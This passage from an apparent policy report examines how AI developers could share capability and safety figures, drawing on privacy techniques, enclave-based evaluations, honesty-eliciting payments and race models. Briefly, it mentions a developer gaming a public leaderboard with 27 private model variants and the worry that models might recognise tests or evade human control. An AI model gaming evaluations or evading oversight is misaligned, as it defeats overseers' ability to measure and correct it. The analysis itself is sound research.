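Anyone who sees a mean of 42.5 can multiply it by four to get a total of 170. A subtracts its own 20 and learns that its rivals average 50, so at least one of them is at 50 or higher. D subtracts its 80 and learns that its rivals average 30. That is valuable to D because it now knows it has a large lead.

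Companies also usually know something about each other already. If A has a fair idea from job advertisements and gossip that B and C are at about 30 and 40, it can work out that D is at about 80.

Publishing several statistics makes this easier. Anyone can calculate the minimum from the mean, median and maximum. The total is 170, the maximum is 80 and the two middle values add up to 70, which leaves 20. B's own figure of 30 must then be one of the middle values, so B can tell that the other is 40. B has all four figures and only has to guess which of the other companies reported which.

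Changes in membership are just as revealing. If D withdraws next quarter and the others report the same figures, the mean falls to 30. The three remaining figures therefore total 90, and subtracting that from the earlier total of 170 gives D's figure, 80. A company that leaves a reporting scheme in protest could thus reveal the number it wanted to hide.

Statistical offices have long dealt with this problem because many industries have only a few large firms. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, written by Linehan and Dineen for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, gives the example of a country with two secretive uranium miners. If total uranium revenue is published, each miner can subtract its own revenue to get its competitor's, even though the total looks harmless to the public.

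The simplest way to protect each company's data is to require a minimum number of contributors. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) sets the minimum for a safe figure at five, based on a British law of 1947 that forbids official statisticians to disclose the number of returns behind a figure if there are fewer than five. An index of four AI developers would fail this test. But Ritchie's *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* calls the popular thresholds of five, ten and twenty entirely subjective and finds an objective statistical basis only for three, the smallest group in which no member can work out another's exact figure by subtracting its own from the total.

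Further rules protect the largest contributors. Under the *p*% rule, a total *T* is safe if, after subtracting the two largest contributions *x*₁ and *x*₂, the remainder is at least *p*% of the largest:

*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ (*p*/100) × *x*₁

The rule is based on what the second-largest company could infer, since that company is usually best placed to estimate the largest company's figure. In the example, subtracting the two largest figures from the total leaves 170 − 80 − 40 = 50, far above the 8 that a *p* of 10% requires. If A and B were at 2% and 3%, the remainder would be only 5 and the total would be unsafe to publish, because C could subtract its own 40 from the total of 125 and conclude that D was at 85% at most. Linehan and Dineen describe a dominance rule under which an office withholds a total if the two largest contributors make up more than 80% of it. The four figures also pass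 this rule, because C and D make up 71% of their total.

Passing these rules would do little to reassure D, because the rules are designed for rivals that know only their own contributions, and AI developers know a fair amount about one another. If D were the only developer outside the US, withholding its figure would not be enough, because readers could work it out by subtracting the US total from the worldwide total. The publisher would have to withhold one of those totals as well, which statisticians call secondary suppression.

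The British rules allow an exception if the business consents in writing, so four AI developers could agree to publish a total that an official statistician would otherwise have to withhold. They would need to know what they were agreeing to. The Government Analysis Function warns that businesses may supply poor data if they do not trust the statistical office to protect it.

### Differential privacy

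Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds random noise to published results to hide individual contributions. The publisher chooses a number ε (epsilon), and replacing any one company's report can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. At an ε of 1 the factor is about 2.7, so even a rival that knows the other three reports can learn only a limited amount about the fourth.

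The amount of noise depends on how far one report can move the result. If four companies each report a share between 0 and 100%, one company can move the mean by up to 25 percentage points. The standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is 25 points divided by ε. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 35 points if ε is 1.

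This much noise makes the index useless. The published mean would miss the true one by more than 25 points about 37% of the time, and it could easily fall below zero. Raising ε to 10 would cut the standard deviation to 3.5 points, but the factor would then be about 22,000 and the formal guarantee would be very weak. Repeated publication requires even more noise, because the values of ε add up. To keep the total for a year at 1, a quarterly index would need noise with a standard deviation of 141 points in each release.

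The method needs many contributors. At an ε of 1, reducing the noise to a standard deviation of two points would take 71 companies. The method could work much better for protecting individual employees than for protecting companies. If one developer surveyed 500 researchers on a scale from 0 to 100, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of less than a third of a point.

### Adding numbers that nobody sees

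Subtraction attacks use the published result, but companies may also worry that someone at the organization collecting the reports could leak them, or that a court could demand them. Secure multi-party computation removes the need for such a collector. Under the usual informal definition, given in *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025), the computation is secure if each party learns nothing beyond its own input and output. Andrew Yao published protocols for this in 1982, and a study of pay in Boston later used the technique to pool employers' data.

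Computing a sum takes only simple arithmetic. Each company splits its number into four random-looking shares, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The companies keep only the last three digits in every calculation, so 2,020 counts as 20.

| Company (its secret) | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Share for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (20) | 312 | 845 | 127 | 736 |
| B (30) | 506 | 91 | 664 | 769 |
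| C (40) | 978 | 233 | 450 | 379 |
| D (80) | 154 | 702 | 389 | 835 |
| Column total | 950 | 871 | 630 | 719 |

Each row adds up to the company's secret. D's shares, for example, add up to 2,080, which counts as 80. A sees only the first column, where D's share is 154, and can't infer D's secret from it because D could have chosen any three-digit number. Each company then announces its column total. The four totals add up to 3,170, which counts as 170, and dividing by four gives the mean of 42.5.

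The method is practical. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) reports a test in which a network of 1,000 computers calculated a mean from secret shares in about 59 seconds on average. More complex protocols can compute a median or a maximum. However, secure computation protects only the inputs. The companies still see the mean, so each can work out the total and subtract its own figure.

The protocol also does not check what the companies enter. If D splits up 40 instead of 80, the protocol correctly computes a mean of 32.5 from a false input, and nobody sees D's number, which might have aroused suspicion. Each company can partly remedy this by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a code made from its number and some random digits. The code reveals nothing by itself, but an auditor can later use it to confirm which number the company entered and compare that number with the company's records.

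### Results that a developer cannot edit

Some figures do not have to come from the developer. A benchmark score depends only on the model, the test questions and the code that runs them, so a computer that neither side can tamper with could produce it. Confidential computing aims to provide this by using secure enclaves, isolated areas inside a processor that protect data even while it is being processed. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), running language models in such hardware is becoming feasible in practice.

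Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions that no model had seen before. Google did not want to hand over its model, and the evaluators did not want to show Google their questions, which could end up in training data. The procedure has four main steps:

1. One party starts the enclave on a cloud computer. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software running inside, using a key that its manufacturer built in.
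2. Both parties compare the fingerprint with the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs only code that both have approved.
4. The enclave releases the results and shuts down.

The UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had earlier tried the same idea on a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that each side could approve or refuse every computation and that the evaluation ran in under two hours. But Trask and colleagues explain that the trial used GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of biology questions. The Gemini test was the first in which both sides had something valuable to protect.

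The test still required a good deal of trust. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, which is supposed to prove what software was running. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and the evaluators accepted that they could not inspect all of it. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and plan to work on them. The model also fit on a single chip, whereas the largest models would need a secure cluster of many machines.

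Once the gaps are closed, four developers could run the same test in enclaves and feed the scores directly into a secure sum, so that none of them could alter its score on the way. They could still choose which model to submit, or run the test many times. Trask and colleagues cite the case of a frontier developer that tried 27 private variants of its model on a public leaderboard and published only the best. Enclaves would prevent this only if the rules also required developers to register every model and every run. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclaves that let users check that the model they are talking to has passed the audit, which would at least stop a developer from testing one model and selling another.

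Enclaves are less useful for measuring the share of research that AI does. They can prove that approved software processed a company's activity logs, but not that the logs are complete or that staff labeled the tasks honestly.

### Paying for honest answers

When nobody can check a report directly, an organizer can try to reward honesty. A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the outcome, so that the forecaster expects the highest reward from stating what it really believes. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that its next model will pass a capability threshold. If the reward were simply proportional to the probability given to whatever happened, the developer would do best to say 100%. The logarithmic rule instead uses the natural logarithm of that probability as the score, so the developer's expected score is −0.61 if it says 70%, −0.69 if it says 50% and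 −0.76 if it says 90%.

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) compare this logarithmic rule with the quadratic and spherical rules. All three reward honesty, and an experiment the paper cites found essentially no difference in the probabilities people gave. The logarithmic rule is the simplest, but unlike the other two, it has no limit on its penalty, so a company that called an event impossible would owe an infinite amount if it happened.

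Scoring rules, like prediction markets, work only if the outcome eventually becomes known. If a developer never releases a model, outsiders may never find out whether it passed the threshold. To avoid needing the outcome, Miller and colleagues proposed scoring each report against another participant's report, a method they call peer prediction.

Their numbers can be applied to several developers testing the same new safeguard, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong safeguard passes a developer's test 85% of the time and a weak one 45% of the time, so 65% of tests succeed overall. A developer whose test failed should conclude that the safeguard is probably weak, but there is still a 54% chance that another developer's test succeeded. If the organizer paid companies for agreeing with one another, this developer would falsely report a success.

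Under peer prediction, the organizer converts each developer's report into a forecast of what another developer will report, then scores that forecast with the logarithmic rule. A reported failure becomes a forecast of a 54% chance that the other developer reports success, and a reported success becomes a forecast of 71%. A developer whose test failed believes the true probability is 54%, so it expects a score of −0.69 if it reports the failure and about −0.76 if it lies. It therefore does best by reporting honestly, as long as the others do too.

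The difference between those two scores is small, and developers care about more than their score. The organizer would have to enlarge the payments enormously to outweigh an outside interest. For a lie worth $50 million, each point of score would have to be worth about $725 million. A developer that truthfully reported a success would then receive some $650 million less if the other developer reported a failure than if it reported a success, and no voluntary scheme could impose such a bet. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) observes that most of this literature assumes participants care only about the payment and not about how anyone uses their information. That assumption is clearly wrong for a company facing regulation.

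Collusion is an even more serious problem. If all the developers report a success whatever their tests show, each scores −0.34, while honest developers average −0.63. No company gains by deviating, because one that expects the others to report a success does best to report one too. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes a weak form of collusion in which participants need only agree in advance on whichever pattern pays the most. Miller and colleagues suggest pairing reports for comparison at random after they are submitted, and sending an outside expert to investigate suspicious patterns. Random pairing is a weak defence when each company has only three possible partners, all of which it knows well. Payments that add up to zero would be better, because the companies could not all profit from colluding, although they could still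 collude for other reasons.

The organizer must also know the probabilities in the example. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking participants for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that are more common than participants predicted. If 25% of them say yes and the typical prediction was 10%, a yes earns the natural logarithm of 2.5, or about 0.92. But *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) notes that Prelec's result assumes an infinite number of participants. With only four developers, each one's answer is a quarter of the total, so a company can make its own answer look surprisingly common just by giving it.

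A later mechanism needs more than six participants to favor honesty over most other patterns of reporting. Even then, honest reports cannot earn more than the reports participants would give if they all agreed to swap the labels, so that "success" means failure and vice versa. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proved this in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* for a large class of mechanisms in which the organizer does not know the probabilities.

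Honest companies can also mislead the organizer if their tests share a flaw. If every developer's test misses the same weakness in the safeguard, their reports agree and the organizer pays them well for a wrong result. Peer prediction rewards information that helps predict other reports, whether or not it is true.

Peer prediction is a poor fit for the original four figures, even without collusion or bias, because each company is measuring something different. D's 80% describes D, and its rivals' figures of 20, 30 and 40% are weak evidence of whether that is true. The method suits questions on which several people have separate evidence about the same fact. For example, several evaluators could judge the same unreleased model, or many of D's researchers could estimate how much of D's work AI does.

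## Economic models of what a published capability signal does to a race

An accurate signal can still do harm. A developer that learns a rival is close behind may cut its safety work to stay ahead, but one that can see a rival slowing down may be willing to slow down as well. Researchers have modeled both reactions, and their models lead to different conclusions about whether competitors should know more about each other.

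### Learning how close the race is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad for a team as a disaster.

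Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. The leader takes every precaution if its lead is 1 or more, and none if the teams are tied.

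Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster, which depends on what the teams know:

| Setting | Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

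Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, and complete ignorance is the safest state in every row. But AI developers already know a good deal about their own capabilities, so a published signal would take them from knowing only their own to knowing everyone's. That change nearly triples the risk for two bitter rivals when μ is 4, lowers it for two milder rivals when μ is 1, and makes little difference with five teams.

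A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a leader that knows every team's capability takes risks when the race is close. If winning depends much more on capability than on cutting corners, the winner is seldom weak but close races are still fairly common, so publishing capabilities does harm. If enmity between teams is low, a leader with even a modest lead acts safely, and publication can help.

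In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A small lead wins more reliably when the race is more decisive. A team that is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time when the decisiveness parameter is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 10. If the race is highly decisive, it is riskier for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. Otherwise it is safer. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut safety drastically. When luck matters, cutting safety improves a team's chances less, so the risk avoided when teams are far apart outweighs the risk added when they are close.

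The race for the atomic bomb, for example, might have been calmer if the US had known more about Germany's progress. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and urged the US government to allow more time for calculations. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

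Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that the effect of a large gap between rivals depends on how hostile they are. A moderately hostile laggard holds off using a risky technology until it catches up. But when rivals are very hostile, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, because the laggard has little to lose by taking the risk.

Developers could also reduce their enmity before the signal appears. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues with a pledge by every firm to donate part of any extremely large profits. Losing is then less bad for a firm, since the winner keeps less. If such a pledge halved the enmity in the table's first row, the risk when everyone's capability is known would fall from 42% to 23%. Firms that already know each other's capabilities would usually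 still want to join the pledge.

### Two firms that can watch each other

In all of the race models above except that of Stafford and colleagues, each team chooses its safety once, so it cannot offer to slow down for as long as its rival does. AI executives have discussed this kind of offer. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it.

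*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, examines when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without enforcement. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits arrives at a rate λ, the hazard. The paper allows the hazard to grow as the firm gets further above the threshold, but it is treated as constant here for simplicity.

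A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*. If both firms pace, they advance together at speed *g*, stay exactly on the threshold, and take no risk. If both race, profits grow faster but a disaster will eventually happen.

Take *r* = 0.3, α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, and let both firms start on the threshold with a profit of 1 per unit of time. Pacing forever is worth

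1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5

to each firm, and racing forever is worth

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.1 + λ).

At a hazard of 0.15, racing is worth 4, so both firms would rather pace. But each would prefer even more to race while the other paces.

If the firms see each other's progress immediately, the outcome depends on where the hazard falls relative to two cutoffs. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), here 0.1, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because racing is worth more than 5 to both. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, here 0.2, and firms respond only to the current state of the race, always racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm could do better by pacing for a while, even against a rival that always races. Between the cutoffs, both pacing and racing are equilibria, and a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

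### The longest lag that allows restraint

Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag *L*. A firm's progress becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only *L* units of time after it happens. Each firm follows a simple rule, which is to pace as long as everything it has seen is consistent with the rival pacing, and otherwise to race forever. A firm that secretly speeds up therefore has *L* units of time before its rival reacts. The payoff from cheating, measured from the moment the faster progress starts to show in profits, is

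*B*(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ *e*^(−(*r* − α + β*g* + λ)*s*) d*s* + *e*^(β(1 − *g*)*L*) ∫_*L*^∞ *e*^(−(*r* − α + β + λ)*s*) d*s*

The first integral covers the time when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. With the numbers above, *r* − α + β*g* is zero and the formula simplifies to

*B*(*L*) = (1 − *e*^(−λ*L*)) / λ + *e*^(−λ*L*) / (0.1 + λ).

At a hazard of 0.15, cheating is worth 4.37 with a lag of one unit, 4.69 with two and 5.20 with four. Pacing is worth 5, so a firm keeps pacing at the two shorter lags and cheats at the longest. At the break-even lag, *L**, of about 3.1 units, the cheater is 1.6 units of capability ahead when its rival notices. As long as no disaster happens, its profits are then 37% higher than if the rival had kept level.

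The result is Proposition 4 of the paper. For this example it gives:

| Hazard λ | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 3.1 |
| 0.18 | 7.1 |
| 0.20 or more | Any lag |

When the hazard λ is below 0.10, a developer gains by racing even if its rival responds at once, so no amount of transparency would help. Transparency is unnecessary when λ is at least 0.20, because even cheating that is never detected would be worth 1/λ, which is then at most 5 and no more than pacing is worth.

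In between, a signal that shortens the lag can make restraint possible. At a hazard of 0.12, cutting the lag from two units to one would be enough. A shorter lag would not guarantee restraint, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. If each firm expects the other to race, both will. According to Fudenberg and Koh, an embedded evaluator such as METR is one way to shorten the lag.

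Restraint depends as much on the firms' beliefs about the hazard as on the lag. The model treats the hazard as known, but in practice developers disagree about it. If published evidence persuaded both firms that the hazard was 0.15 rather than 0.12, the tolerable lag would nearly triple. Evidence that lowered their estimate below 0.10 would end the restraint.

The unit of time has no fixed length. If it were a year, even the limit of 1.1 would be far longer than the two or three months between the end of Model 3's training and the release of Mythos 5.2. But the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the real ones. If all four rates (*r*, α, β and λ) doubled, *L** would halve, so a lag that is short enough today could become too long as the race speeds up.

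The model also leaves out internal deployment. In the model, hidden capabilities earn nothing and pose no risk until the firm deploys them, but AI developers use unreleased systems to build the next ones. A developer that cheated could therefore use its secret lead to speed up its research immediately. That would make cheating more attractive, though facing the risk earlier would make it less so.

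### The speed of monitoring

In the earlier *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a starker choice, in which firms advance at full speed until they stop permanently. The risk ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point in every equilibrium, provided the risk is high enough for such a point to exist. A firm at that point knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and want to stop too.

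If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may keep racing forever. A firm that stopped would fall behind and stay exposed to its rival's risks for a long time before the rival found out and stopped too. In one of the paper's examples, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium if the average delay is under 15 units of time. With longer delays, equilibria in which they stop still exist, but there is also one in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When monitoring is fast, firms overshoot the stopping point by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

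Faster news can backfire if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops, and gives only an 8% chance that it is not. In the paper's example, the effect of the average delay is then:

- **Longer than 2.3 units:** the firms may stop together, though they may also race forever.
- **Between 0.56 and 2.3 units:** they always race until the disaster.
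- **Shorter than 0.56 units:** it pays to stop first, and restraint becomes possible again.

In the middle range, news is fast enough that each firm prefers to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, but too slow for either to risk stopping first, so neither stops. With these numbers, better monitoring has this harmful effect only if each firm puts the chance that its rival would ever stop at roughly 7% to 12%. That is extreme distrust for companies whose leaders publicly favor slowing down together, though it may be less extreme for rival governments.

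### Publishing a score or publishing the research

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), disclosure slows the race through a different mechanism. The paper models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the illustrative baseline, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint value would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

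Gan finds that if each lab immediately published all its capability findings, the labs would choose the slower pace without a rule requiring it. No lab could then get ahead of the others, so none would gain by hurrying, and each would weigh the full risk that its research added. In practice, openness would fall short of this because publication takes time, labs would keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

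A published score would not have this effect, because a rival cannot use it to build a better model. Safety audits do not have this effect either. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits. The accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much as before from speeding up.

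### Overreaction to a public number

People who read a signal also care about how others will react to it. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want their actions to fit the facts and to match what others do. They put extra weight on public information because it helps them predict one another. Suppose a reader's private information is as accurate as a published index. A reader who cared only about the facts would give each half the weight, but one who cares equally about matching others gives the index two thirds, so any error in the index has a larger effect.

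More public information can then make people worse off. Svensson (2005), in a reply subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, objected that this happens only in very special circumstances, and the mathematics supports this. Making the index more precise can do harm only if readers care more about matching others than about the facts, and the index starts out less than an eighth as precise as each reader's private information (precision is one divided by the variance of the error). Few outsiders know that much about unreleased models, but developers know more about one another, so the harmful case is more likely for them.

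When each developer in a race cuts safety because it expects the others to do so, developers have a strong reason to match one another. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) shows that such a motive makes actions more sensitive to public information and increases overall volatility. An error in a published capability figure could therefore push every developer in the same direction at once.

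### Why the models disagree

The race models make different assumptions about what rivals learn and what they can do about it.

| Model | What rivals learn | Can they respond to each other over time? | Effect of knowing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each team's fixed capability | No | Raises or lowers risk, depending on enmity and the importance of capability |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each team's fixed capability | No | Lowers risk unless the race is highly decisive |
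| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Whether a rival has sped up | Yes | Makes restraint possible at medium hazards |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether a rival has stopped | Yes | Usually helps, but can hurt under severe distrust |
| Gan | The research itself | No | Slows the race to the coordinated pace |

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team cannot change its capability, so rivals who learn about it find out only how hard they must compete. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model instead learn about each other's choices. A firm that expects its rival to see and respond to what it does has a reason to act differently.

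The models also differ in how they represent safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets ahead by skimping on precautions, and a close race makes this tempting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can only go faster or slower, so it cannot capture the harm that a published near-tie might do to safety work. The one-shot models have a different limit, since they cannot capture the benefit of catching a cheater.

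A real signal could both support restraint and speed up the race. If developers have at least a tacit understanding that they will hold back, the signal lets them check that the others are doing so. If they have no such understanding, publishing a rival's speed-up mainly gives the others a reason to hurry. This suggests that detailed signals about individual companies would be more useful after some agreement on pace than before it.

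Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, either. Gan set the strength of competition so that labs in the model would devote half their computing power to research. A lab one year ahead of two equal rivals then has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize. Luck matters a lot in such a race, which favors disclosure in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, but the 55% figure comes from an assumption, not data on real companies.

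### Whether an anonymous aggregate would be enough

The leader cannot tell from an average of four firms' figures how close the runner-up is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that gap determines how safe the leader can be without losing the race. Hiding the gap would make the leader less alarmed when the race is close and less reassured when its lead is large.

The kind of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe does not require firms to know who committed a breach, since a firm can respond to any breach by racing. But an average across firms makes a breach harder to detect than separate figures would. If four firms are pacing at a speed of 0.5 and one secretly goes to 1, the average speed rises only to 0.625. A lead at one firm moves the average capability by a quarter as much, while averaging four independent errors only halves the error. The lead must therefore grow twice as large,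 which takes twice as long, before it stands out as clearly as it would in the firm's own figure.

Publishing an average instead of individual figures can matter as much as a longer deployment lag. If individual figures revealed a breach after 0.8 units of time, the average would reveal it after 1.6. Going by the two-firm limits, both would be fast enough at a hazard of 0.15, but at 0.12 only the individual figures would be fast enough.

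If the cheater reported truthfully, the maximum would work better than the average, because in this model the danger depends only on the leader. But unless an inspector could identify the cheater, the other firms would have to respond against everyone, including those that had kept to the agreed pace.

An aggregate contains no research, so it would not have the kind of effect Gan describes. It could still cause the overreaction Morris and Shin describe, because everyone would read the same number.

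### Informing outsiders or provoking rivals

The race models mostly describe what competitors do with a signal. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the signal's value to everyone else matters more. ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR, had asked him to write it at a time when many people who worried about AI takeover thought that publishing test results would speed up AI development.

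On this view, the main danger is that people underestimate AI. Companies that underestimate it invest too little in precautions, and even careful ones may wrongly assume that a model cannot recognize a test or evade human control. Governments respond largely to what AI can do, so they act too late if they underestimate it. Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. He called the second figure a wild guess.

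Christiano gave several reasons why the harm should be small. The people pushing hardest for progress already know what the models can do and are running into diminishing returns, while outsiders have much more to learn. Earlier investment also uses up opportunities that would otherwise speed up progress later. For AI agents, Christiano guessed that each day of acceleration now would slow later progress by half a day. If a day near the arrival of very powerful AI is worth two days now, as he also guessed, the loss and gain cancel out. He thought a later day was worth even more for policy work.

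The argument is strongest for released models, which competitors can test for themselves, and weaker for unreleased ones, because rivals may learn as much from a disclosure as governments do. A public finding that one company's unreleased model was far ahead would give its competitors a new reason to hurry.

Disclosing how a company uses its computing power raises the same worry. If a developer reported moving chips from serving customers to capability research, rivals might take this as the start of a sprint. They could easily overestimate how much the move would shorten the race. In Gan's calibration, raising the research share from 50% to 60% brings the end of the race forward by only about one month out of 18, and halving it from 50% to 25% delays the end by about four months. A developer might also move chips for a harmless reason, such as a drop in customer demand.

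In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a race in response deters cheating, and with accurate information no firm ever has to carry it out. With noisy information, a misread shift in computing power could start a race that never ends. A workable arrangement would need a milder first response, such as an inspection.

Sharing less with the public may also help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* gives an example in which revealing some of the facts to both sides of a conflict helps only the defender, while revealing all of them does not help. The example concerns opponents whose interests conflict completely, unlike those of AI developers. It still gives some support to Charnock and colleagues' recommendation that sensitive details, which could include compute shifts, go to regulators and not to the public. Rivals could not then respond to a breach themselves, so the government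 would have to be willing and able to respond for them.

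## Experiments on honest reporting

The disclosure models assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence, and that companies and auditors tell the truth when it is in their interest. Researchers have tested these assumptions on laboratory subjects, environmental auditors and academic psychologists.

### Readers who are too trusting of silence

Unraveling requires readers to treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether they do in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so unraveling stopped partway.

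The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback, so senders benefited from withholding bad news.

Even a minority of trusting readers can make silence worthwhile. In the earlier example, firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and firms below a threshold *t* stay silent. Suppose a share *n* of buyers ignore the silence and value a silent firm at 0.5, while the rest correctly value it at *t*/2. If the price is the average of these valuations, a firm at the threshold is indifferent when

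*t* = 0.5*n* + (1 − *n*)*t*/2, which gives *t* = *n* / (1 + *n*).

If a quarter of buyers are this trusting, the lowest 20% of firms stay silent, and the share rises to the lowest third if half of buyers are. In both cases, silent firms are priced at twice their average worth.

Regulators and investors read company reports for a living and may be more skeptical than laboratory subjects. But experience helps only if they eventually learn what companies left out. People who buy a bad product usually discover that it is bad, whereas outsiders may never learn about a model that its developer does not release. The publisher of an AI index could provide some feedback by listing the questions each company left unanswered and later adding whatever came to light. The experiment is evidence that readers need feedback, but not that this method would work.

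### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. Plants that disclosed their audit fees reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

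Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years on an experiment with 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
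- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

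Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This gave the researchers two measurements of the same pollutants at each plant.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
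| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

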